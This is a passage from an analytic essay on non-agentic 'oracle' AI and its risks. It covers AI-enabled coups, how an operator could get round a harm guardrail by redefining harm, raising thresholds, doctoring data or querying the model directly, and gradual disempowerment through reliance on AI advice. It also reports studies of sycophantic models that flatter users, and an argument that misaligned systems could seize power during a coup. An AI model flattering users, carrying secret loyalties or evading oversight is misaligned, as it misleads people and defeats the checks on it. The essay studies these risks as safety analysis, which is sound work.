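The advantage comes largely from being the only one with the adviser. Suppose a fund makes 1,000 even-money bets on prices in a year, staking a tenth of its money on each (all the numbers in this section are invented). By guessing, it would be right half the time. With an honest forecaster, it is right 55% of the time, and in a typical year its money grows about 150-fold. Its bets would soon be large enough to move prices, so it couldn't keep growing this fast for long, but it could get very rich first. If every fund had the same forecasts, prices would already reflect them and the advantage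 would disappear.

A campaign could likewise have the Predictor rank 10,000 draft speeches by how likely each is to persuade a particular group of voters. The Predictor's answers can be honest even if the top-ranked speech is a lie, since it may well be true that most of these voters will believe the false claim. In weapons research, an adviser that could predict which of 20 designs would work might save a state years of failed prototypes.

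*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains that a modest lead can also widen if growth keeps speeding up, even if everyone is on the same growth path. If output takes 16 months to double, then 8, 4, 2 and 1, a group that is four months ahead has about 1.2 times its rival's output after the first doubling and nearly five times as much after the fifth. With a constant doubling time of 16 months, the ratio would stay at 1.2. The leader could then make its advantage permanent by buying up minerals, chip materials or sites for power stations before others realise their value.

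Growth that fast probably needs AI systems that both plan the work and do it. If people have to build every factory and run every experiment, the doubling time can't shrink to a month, and rivals have more time to catch up or steal the system. So the argument from compounding growth is weaker for a company running an oracle than for one running many agents.

An adviser like this does not have to be right every time to help a would-be ruler, who needs only to be better informed than the people who might stop him. The fund got rich while being wrong 45% of the time. Some people still doubt that such an adviser is possible at all. *Myth of the AI Oracle* (Brenner, 2026) argues that gaps in the data and the nature of AI reasoning will stop AI from ending surprises in intelligence work or replacing strategic judgement. The paper may well be right about surprises, since whether a particular minister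 will resign tomorrow may depend on a conversation that nobody recorded.

### Which kinds of coup need agents

The most detailed study of the danger is a 2025 report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, *AI-enabled coups*. They think that the likeliest plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects, and that a coup could happen even in an established democracy. They describe three things that advanced AI would change:

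- Leaders could replace the people they depend on with AI systems loyal only to them.
- Someone could build secret loyalties into AI systems that appear to serve an institution.
- A few people could have exclusive access to abilities useful in a coup, such as weapons design, hacking and strategic planning.

The first of these matters so much because even a dictator needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out decisions and workers to keep the economy going. Any of them can refuse, leak the plan or just work slowly. An army of obedient machines would end that restraint, and an oracle can't supply one. Sorting the report's mechanisms this way gives a mixed picture:

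| Mechanism | Does it need agents? | What a goalless adviser could still contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing soldiers and police | Yes | Estimates of which units would obey |
| Replacing officials and company staff | Yes | Drafts of their paperwork, and advice on which of them a plan can do without |
| Secret loyalties | Yes, if the system is to act on them | Slanted answers, if somebody has doctored its data |
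| Hacking military systems | Partly | Weaknesses to exploit, and code for people to run |
| Secret weapons research | Partly | Designs, which engineers would have to build and test |
| Political strategy, propaganda and legal loopholes | No | Nearly all the thinking |

Advice also makes refusal less of an obstacle by helping a plotter avoid people who would refuse. For example, a general might need five other commanders to join him, any of whom could report him. If he chooses by instinct and each has a 20% chance of reporting him, the chance that nobody does is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If a predictor with access to personnel files and private messages finds five who each have only a 3% chance of reporting him, the chance that nobody does rises to 0.97⁵, or about 86%.

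A system that only answers questions could also help a government seize power through surveillance, because it could predict who will do something forbidden. *Narrow AI Nanny* argues that the intelligence service of a nuclear superpower could gain a decisive advantage using only narrow AI, and then watch the whole world for people who might build an unauthorised superintelligence. The essay proposes this as a way to make AI safer, but a government could use the same system to predict who will organise a strike.

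Suppose a country of 50 million people has 5,000 protest organisers, and its police can watch 20,000 people. If the police chose people at random, they would be watching about two organisers. If they chose people flagged by a predictor, and one in ten of those was an organiser, they would be watching 2,000. Officers would still have to make the arrests, but the regime could manage with far fewer willing officers.

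*Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, written a month after Anthropic announced a model it considered too dangerous to release, suggests that such a model's hacking ability makes some coups more plausible by reducing the number of people needed to cause targeted disruption. Mythos can work as an agent. A coalition using an oracle would also need people to enter commands, though perhaps only a handful. This complicates the case for keeping dangerous models closed, because withholding a model from the public also gives a few people exclusive access to it.

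A non-agentic design therefore removes the most dangerous change, a workforce that never refuses. It also limits plotters' hacking and weapons research, because they need more people and more time. It hardly affects the help they can get with strategy, propaganda or choosing accomplices. In an established democracy, a coup would still need the cooperation of thousands of people, so advice alone probably adds much less risk than robot soldiers would.

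Even the part of the risk that a non-agentic design removes stays removed only if the operators keep the system non-agentic. They hold the weights and write the scaffold, so nobody is better placed to turn it into an agent.

### A safer accomplice

One question in the LessWrong forum's discussion of the report was whether a human takeover might at least make an AI takeover less likely. One reply argued that a human takeover would mostly replace outcomes in which nobody takes over. Someone attempting a coup with AI has to trust the AI systems to seize power and can't easily have people supervise them at the same time, which makes it very easy for misaligned systems to take power for themselves.

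A goalless adviser breaks this link. If a coup succeeds with its help, the world has a human dictator but no AI system with plans of its own. This also makes the adviser attractive to plotters. One reason to hesitate before using an AI army is that it might not hand over power afterwards, and a plotter who relies on an honest Predictor and a few hundred loyal soldiers avoids that risk.

The Predictor can't refuse to help someone seize power. A developer can train an agent to turn down requests to overthrow a government, and Davidson and colleagues want developers to adopt rules against such help. But consequence invariance prevents developers from training the Predictor to refuse. In 2014, a commenter on *Superintelligence 15* thought the danger of a tyrant controlling an oracle was a reason to want the system to have some autonomy, such as the ability to refuse a genocidal command.

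It would be a mistake to make too much of this difference, though.

An executive who controls training can retrain an agent until it stops refusing, and outsiders may find that hard to detect. Scientist AI's designers would put the refusal in the guardrail instead, as a written rule that others can read. Whether that restrains the executive depends on who writes the rule and who can change it.

### Who decides what counts as harm

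The guardrail withholds any answer that would raise the log-odds of a chosen harm by more than a set threshold. Bengio and colleagues say that people should choose the harm, because the choice is a value judgement, and they don't try to settle which choice is right. They say that a definition of harm that could withstand determined attempts to get round it would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself.

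In one of the paper's examples of harm, which fits a coup quite well, the system causes economic, computational or political resources to become concentrated beyond some limit in a single actor, possibly a third party. According to the paper, this would probably require sustained deception, with many plausible answers that together steer towards the concentration. But an operator who openly asks for a plan and gets an honest one hasn't been deceived, and the paper's guarantee doesn't cover deliberate misuse of an honest Predictor.

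The guardrail could still stop such an operator if it were set up to do so. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and an answer would raise the log-odds that a president makes himself irremovable by 1.1, which roughly triples a small risk. The guardrail would withhold the answer, even from the president. However, a president who controls the system has several ways round this:

- He can redefine the harm as a seizure of power by anyone outside the government.
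- He can leave the definition alone and raise the threshold to 1.2.
- He can choose the training data, for instance by removing records of how past leaders dismantled their courts. The Predictor would then honestly underestimate the danger. Bengio and colleagues assume that nobody has engineered the data or the prior in this way.
- He can query the Predictor directly, without the guardrail.

The theorem wouldn't reveal the first trick, because under the theorem a Predictor is dangerous only relative to the chosen definition of harm. If that definition leaves out a takeover by the operator, a Predictor that helps with one can pass as safe.

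A biased definition of harm can also turn the guardrail against other people. If harm is defined as "public unrest", the system might, without lying to anyone, withhold answers from a union planning a strike while advising the ministry that wants to break the strike.

Even a well-intentioned designer would find this harm hard to define. A limit on any actor's share of the world's computing power might block advice to a successful chip maker and allow advice to a junta in a small country. A ban on illegal seizures of power fails if the ruler changes the law first. A better definition might be gaining power that elections, courts and rivals can no longer take away. That wording is vague, but the Predictor is meant to evaluate several readings of a statement, and the guardrail could act on the more worrying ones.

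### Keys, audits and public ownership

The obvious remedy is to require several people's approval to run the Predictor, edit the definition of harm or change the threshold. For example, five people could each hold a cryptographic key, with three keys needed for any of these actions. If each keyholder has a 10% chance of joining a plot, independently of the others, the chance that at least three would join is about 0.9%, compared with 10% if one person were in charge.

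That calculation fails if the keyholders have something in common. If the president appointed all five, they might all agree for the same reason. A commenter on *Superintelligence 15* compared the arrangement to the separate keys for launching nuclear weapons, and asked how anyone would know that every keyholder was honest. An operator could also ask the oracle which keyholders would be easiest to win over, just as the general did with his commanders. The keys should therefore cover ordinary questions too, or at least the records of them. Bostrom similarly argued that the rules for who asks what, in which order, and who sees the answers could be very important.

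Auditors could read a random 1% of those records. If a plot takes 500 incriminating queries, they would have over a 99% chance of reading at least one. If it takes only 20, the chance is about 18%, and a single broad question might be enough to get a complete plan. Auditors could also have a second copy of the Predictor screen every query, provided that the operator can't alter that copy or the records. Bengio and colleagues require explicit, audited criteria for the scaffold's choices, but checking that the scaffold follows its rules won't help if the rules favour the operator.

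Safeguards against human coups can raise the risk of an AI takeover. Another reply in the LessWrong discussion pointed out that if a human takeover is only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, people have to check how each measure affects both risks. A measure that cut the chance of a human takeover from 5% to 3% but raised the chance of an AI takeover from 5% to 5.3% would then do more harm than good. The reply's example of a measure that reduces both risks is a government insisting on more alignment audits because it fears a coup. This conflict mostly goes away with a truly goalless system, which is a point in favour of non-agentic designs.

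Public ownership would take the choice of how to use the system away from a company's executives, but it might give that choice to a head of state, whom Davidson and colleagues also list as a likely plotter. A system owned jointly by several countries would be harder for one leader to capture. The owners could still agree to use it against everyone else, and a rival state that feared this might try to sabotage it. The owners would also have to agree on a definition of harm, and governments often disagree about whether a change of power is a coup or a revolution.

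Davidson and colleagues favour sharing powerful capabilities among several independent groups. A parliament, the courts and the opposition could each have their own access to the oracle and the right to ask about the government's plans. If a judge and the president's lawyers supplied the same facts and asked whether a decree would make the president much harder to remove, an honest system would give both the same estimate. This would end the exclusive access that makes the oracle valuable to a plotter. But giving access to a parliament of 600 members would also create 600 more accounts for outsiders to steal, and a judge who received a clear warning would still need police officers willing to enforce her ruling.

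## Dependence on AI advice

Giving parliament, the courts and the opposition their own access to an oracle would end one leader's monopoly, but all of them might come to depend on it. A system that never acts can still gain control if the people who do act always follow its recommendations. This can happen without anyone planning it, and each step towards it can look sensible.

### How good advice displaces judgement

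A river authority that decides every day how far to open a dam's gates might start asking an oracle what to do.

1. The advice proves good. In the first year, engineers compare every recommendation with their own calculations, and the oracle is right more often than they are.
2. Checking declines. The engineers check one recommendation in ten, then only the surprising ones.
3. Skills fade. Experienced engineers retire, and their successors have never planned a release of water themselves.
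4. The authority reorganises. It stops updating its own model of the river and halves its engineering staff. The town allows new houses near the water, because there hasn't been a flood for years.
5. Refusing the advice becomes costly. An engineer who overrules the oracle and floods the houses will lose her job, while one who follows it and floods them has an excuse.

After ten years the authority can still legally ignore the oracle, but nobody there could run the dam without it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes this kind of outcome as formal authority that outlasts effective influence. Under its definition, people are permanently disempowered only if they have also lost every realistic means of regaining that influence. The river authority hasn't, because it could hire engineers and rebuild its model within a few years. A society that depended on AI in the same way for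 farming, medicine, law and defence would find recovery much harder, because few people would be left to teach the others.

### Do people stop checking?

Medicine has the best evidence on the early steps, and it shows why people come to trust these systems. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Swedish trial of breast screening with about 106,000 women. AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the work of reading the scans by 44%, so a clinic would need a good reason to turn it down.

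Relying on AI advice becomes a problem when the advice is wrong. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez also reviews, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

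An AI's failure to flag a problem can also mislead people. Ten British screening specialists read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For the cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them.

The advice in both experiments contained far more errors than a real product would make, and no patient's health depended on the answers. The experiments show that experts can defer to bad advice, but not how often they do so at work. Human advice can cause the same problem. When researchers gave doctors the same wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert, it harmed their answers about equally.

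Good AI advice doesn't automatically make people dependent on it, at least not at first. In a trial with 50 physicians, those who could consult GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult diagnostic cases and those who couldn't scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial didn't measure why the physicians gained so little, but one possible reason is that they dismissed correct suggestions.

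Legal and professional pressure may lead experts to defer to AI advice. Sánchez explains that a doctor may be liable for misdiagnosis after following a wrong recommendation, or for ignoring available information after rejecting a correct one. If nearly every hospital used the same system, a doctor who rejected its correct recommendation would probably be harder to defend than one who followed a wrong one. Allan Tucker, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), similarly suggests that an expert who imagines having to justify overruling the AI after a mistake may find it safer to agree.

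### Do skills fade?

The best-known evidence of fading skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. Because the centres switched the AI on or off according to the date, the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

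The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 unaided examinations before they began using AI and in 22.4% of 648 unaided examinations afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Something other than the AI may have caused it. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told Science Media Centre Spain that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. He also doubted that people with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. They may just have changed their habits.

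A later Norwegian trial found no loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) had 13 doctors perform 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% of examinations in the three phases. Less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then to 36.3% without it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, their final rate was no better or worse than their first. The final rate is imprecise because three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in that phase.

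The evidence that AI erodes existing skills is mixed and covers only one kind of task. Every doctor in the two studies had learned the job without AI, so neither study could observe the loss that matters most for long-term dependence. Someone who trains with AI from the first day has no earlier skill to fall back on. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that organisations save money immediately by replacing staff with AI, while eroding the human abilities that keep complex systems governable. For example, a firm that stops hiring junior engineers saves their salaries this year but has no senior engineers 15 years later.

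### Flattery and delegated decisions

An adviser can also encourage dependence by telling people what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 language models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The test included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's readers had judged all 2,000 writers to be in the wrong, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases.

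Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. After eight rounds, people with the chatbot that endorsed them felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. In another experiment, the researchers told some people that the advice came from AI and others that it came from a person. People thought less of the advice if they believed it came from AI, but it influenced them just as much.

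The experiments establish a bad incentive, since users prefer the adviser that misleads them and companies have little reason to change it. They don't show that anybody became unable to decide alone, and they didn't study institutions. "Dependence" here means that after one conversation, people said they would come back. The experiments had no neutral adviser, so part of the difference may come from the disapproving chatbot.

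*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain et al., 2026) looked for harm in real use of AI. It defines a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about it are false, her value judgements aren't really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Under this definition, losing a skill isn't always disempowering. For example, a sailor who can no longer navigate by the stars can still go where she wants if she has GPS.

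The researchers had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 rate 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. About 1 in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion about being watched. Milder problems were more common. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with under 1% of those on software.

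In all, 0.048% of conversations showed signs that the user had actually adopted a distorted belief. In another 0.018%, users had acted against their own values, typically by sending a message that Claude had drafted. Some regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because few people return to a chatbot to report a regret. In separate data from users who gave feedback, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers aren't sure why. Those users also rated such conversations more favourably than average.

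These rates are hard to translate into a risk of catastrophe. The researchers saw only single conversations, so they couldn't tell whether anyone became less independent over several years. The users were also ordinary consumers, not people with military power. A chatbot that misled a head of state about a rival's intentions could do enormous harm, far more than one that misled 1,000 people about their partners. A survey of average users can't show how likely a chatbot is to mislead a leader in this way.

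### Correct advice that makes everyone worse off

Advice can harm a group even when every answer is honest and correct. A standard example is Braess's paradox, which the mathematician Dietrich Braess described in 1968.

Every morning 4,000 drivers travel from a suburb to a city. The northern route starts with a narrow bridge, which takes T/100 minutes if T drivers use it, and continues on a motorway that always takes 45 minutes. The southern route starts with a 45-minute motorway and ends with a narrow tunnel, which also takes T/100 minutes. The drivers split evenly, so each trip takes

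2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes

The city then opens a short link from the end of the bridge to the start of the tunnel. Driving along it takes almost no time. The first driver who asks an oracle for the fastest route learns that she should take the bridge, the link and the tunnel, which will take her about 20 + 20 = 40 minutes. That's true, and it's the best answer for the next driver as well. But as more people follow the advice, the bridge and the tunnel fill up. Once all 4,000 do, each trip takes

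4,000/100 + 4,000/100 = 80 minutes

Going back to an old route wouldn't help a driver, because it would now take 40 + 45 = 85 minutes. The oracle is still right to recommend the link, even though everyone's trip takes 15 minutes longer than before the link opened.

Well-informed drivers would end up in the same jam without AI, so the paradox isn't a fault in the oracle. A trusted adviser changes how many people find the shortcut and use it. If only 400 drivers know about the shortcut, their trip takes 44 minutes and everyone else's takes 67. The average is then 64.7 minutes, slightly better than the original 65. It returns to 65 with 1,000 users and reaches 80 with all 4,000.

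The oracle could also help solve the problem. If the mayor asked about closing the link, it would correctly answer that this would save everyone 15 minutes, and she has the authority to close it. Rival countries have no common authority that could make such a decision for them. An honest adviser might correctly tell each of two governments that it would be safer with more missiles, whatever the other does. Both could follow this advice and end up poorer and in more danger.

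### One adviser, many decision-makers

If many institutions consult the same system, they will make the same mistakes at the same time. Suppose 20 countries each decide how much grain to store, and each has its own forecaster with a 5% chance of missing a coming drought. If the forecasters' errors are independent, on average one country will be unprepared, and the others can sell it grain. The chance that ten or more are unprepared is roughly 1 in 90 million.

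Now suppose all 20 switch to a single oracle that misses only 2% of droughts. The average number of unprepared countries falls from 1 to 0.4, so each government has made a sensible choice. But there is now a 2% chance that all 20 are unprepared at once and none has grain to sell.

The comparison overstates how independent human forecasters' errors are, since forecasters share data, textbooks and intellectual fashions. Even so, a common adviser removes much of the variety that remains. It also makes second opinions less useful, because a ministry, its auditor and a newspaper that all ask the same oracle are relying on a single opinion.

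Shared errors can last a long time because each user sees too few cases to tell an occasional mistake from a pattern. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. According to Sánchez, the hospitals hadn't recognised how badly it performed.

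Another of Sánchez's examples is more worrying for an honest predictor, because the program did what its developers trained it to do. It chose patients for extra care by predicting how much they would cost. Less money is spent on Black patients than on other patients who are equally ill, so the program picked too few of them. When researchers simulated a version that measured illness instead, the proportion of Black patients selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. An oracle could predict costs accurately for every hospital in a country, and all of them could still treat its predictions as a measure of need.

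### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is the most influential account of how people might lose control without a takeover. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people's interests partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. As AI replaces human labour and thinking, these systems could keep running while responding less and less to what people want. People would lose influence through voting and consumer choice, as well as the less visible influence they have because they are needed. Losses in one area would speed up losses in another, for instance if companies that no longer needed workers used their wealth to change the law.

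A large part of this argument requires AI to do people's work. An adviser that never acts can bring about only some of it.

| Loss of influence | Does AI have to replace human labour? | What reliance on advice could do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Workers can't win anything by striking | Yes | Reduce the number of experts an employer needs |
| Governments can manage without taxpayers and soldiers | Yes | Very little, since people still earn the money and carry out the orders |
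| AI-made culture displaces what people make | Mostly | Lead people to adopt the system's wording and opinions |
| Officials no longer judge policies for themselves | No | Nearly all of it |
| Voters can't tell whether a policy serves them | No | Nearly all of it, if their sources of information use the same system |

Non-agentic designs therefore preserve workers' power to refuse, just as they leave a would-be dictator dependent on soldiers. This protection is weaker in office work, because an oracle can replace much human thinking without taking any action. If it lets one policy analyst do the work of five, a ministry can dismiss the other four. The remaining analyst can still go on strike, but may be unable to propose a different policy.

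Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that people in such scenarios slide towards disaster with little resistance, which history gives little reason to expect. The scenarios include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. Jedlička thinks that the expectation alone of very advanced AI could provoke major social conflict before the technology arrives, and that the future could then branch or reverse in ways these scenarios omit.

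That is a strong objection to the parts about labour, since people notice when they lose their jobs. It has less force against reliance on advice, because it's hard to organise a protest against something each person finds helpful. People choose advice freely and often enjoy it, and the participants in the sycophancy experiments preferred the chatbot that was worse for them.

A post on the Alignment Forum, *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, goes further and questions whether handing over decisions means losing control. It argues that human leaders can be selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that AI that does what people intend might handle hard problems much better. People could then end up with more control over their situation, and refusing AI's help could be a grave mistake. The post adds that a slow problem, unlike an AI takeover or a coup, gives people time to understand it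 and respond, and that they could use AI to do so.

The river authority example supports both sides of this dispute. Its oracle prevented floods for ten years, which is what the town wanted. But the authority can respond to a problem only if someone notices it, and it has dismissed many of the people who would. The two sides disagree largely about whether institutions keep enough independent skill to detect a decline and reverse it. They also differ in their values, since some would call it a catastrophe if people lived well but no longer influenced how their society develops, while others would consider that a good trade.

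### What an honest adviser would change

Scientist AI should be much less prone to flattery than today's chatbots. Bengio and colleagues cite sycophancy as a current example of misalignment, and they want a Predictor with no tendency to tell users what they want to hear. If a man writes that his colleagues are plotting against him, contextualization should keep the system from taking his word for it.

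Calibration would also help. A system is calibrated if events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. In the conversations Sharma and colleagues studied, the most common ways of distorting reality were flattering agreement and false precision about things nobody could know. The most common subject was what another person thought or felt. A calibrated system that had read a few text messages from someone's boyfriend might give a 40% chance that he wants to break up, which would at least make the uncertainty clear.

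Honesty does less to prevent users from delegating their decisions. A user could ask the Predictor which of 20 draft replies her boyfriend is most likely to answer warmly, send the top one, and do the same for the next message. Even if every estimate were accurate, she would still be letting a machine make her decisions in the relationship. A company could also add a charming chatbot to soften the Predictor's answers, since customers seem to like that.

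The harder problem is that an honest adviser would deserve more trust, so people would check its advice less. Suppose that checking a recommendation costs the river authority $1,000 and catches every error, and that an uncaught error costs $100,000 on average. If the oracle is wrong once in 50 recommendations, a check prevents $2,000 of damage on average, so it is worth doing. If the oracle is wrong once in 1,000, a check prevents only $100 of damage on average, so the authority should stop checking. Its average cost per recommendation then falls from $1,000 to $100.

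That decision is correct until something changes. A warmer climate might alter how the river behaves, or somebody might tamper with the data. If the error rate went back up to one in 50, the authority would lose an average of $2,000 per recommendation and might take years to find out why. Operators who wanted to seize power would also find it easier to slant advice that nobody checks. And one of those rare errors could destroy the dam, which the average loss does not show.

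Calibrated probabilities can show people which recommendations to check. Engineers will know to check one with a 60% chance of being right, but they will approve one with a 99.9% chance without checking, so most of the errors that affect the river will come from confident recommendations. If the data contain no examples of a certain kind of flood, even an honest Predictor can be confidently wrong about it, and every authority that uses it will make the same mistake.

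A reputation for honesty might also make the remaining errors more persuasive. In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, flattering advice had a stronger effect on people who considered the adviser objective. This evidence is only suggestive, because the advice was biased and people merely perceived the adviser as objective.

Institutions can maintain their skills by working without the AI on some days, as the Polish centres did for research. A river authority could plan its own water releases for one week in ten and compare the results with the oracle's recommendations. This would keep its engineers in practice and reveal any decline in the oracle's accuracy. Sánchez suggests measuring how well staff perform without AI and how often they overrule it, though these measures still need testing as warning signs. Countries could also pay for a second predictor, built by a different team from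 different data.

These measures cost money every year, and in most years they will find no problems. They also bring back the slow human work that gives developers a reason to prefer agents. A hospital or bank that skips the practice days will look more efficient than its competitors until the system fails, so regulators would probably have to make the practice days compulsory. Regulators would also need their own staff who can tell when engineers have secretly consulted the oracle during an exercise.
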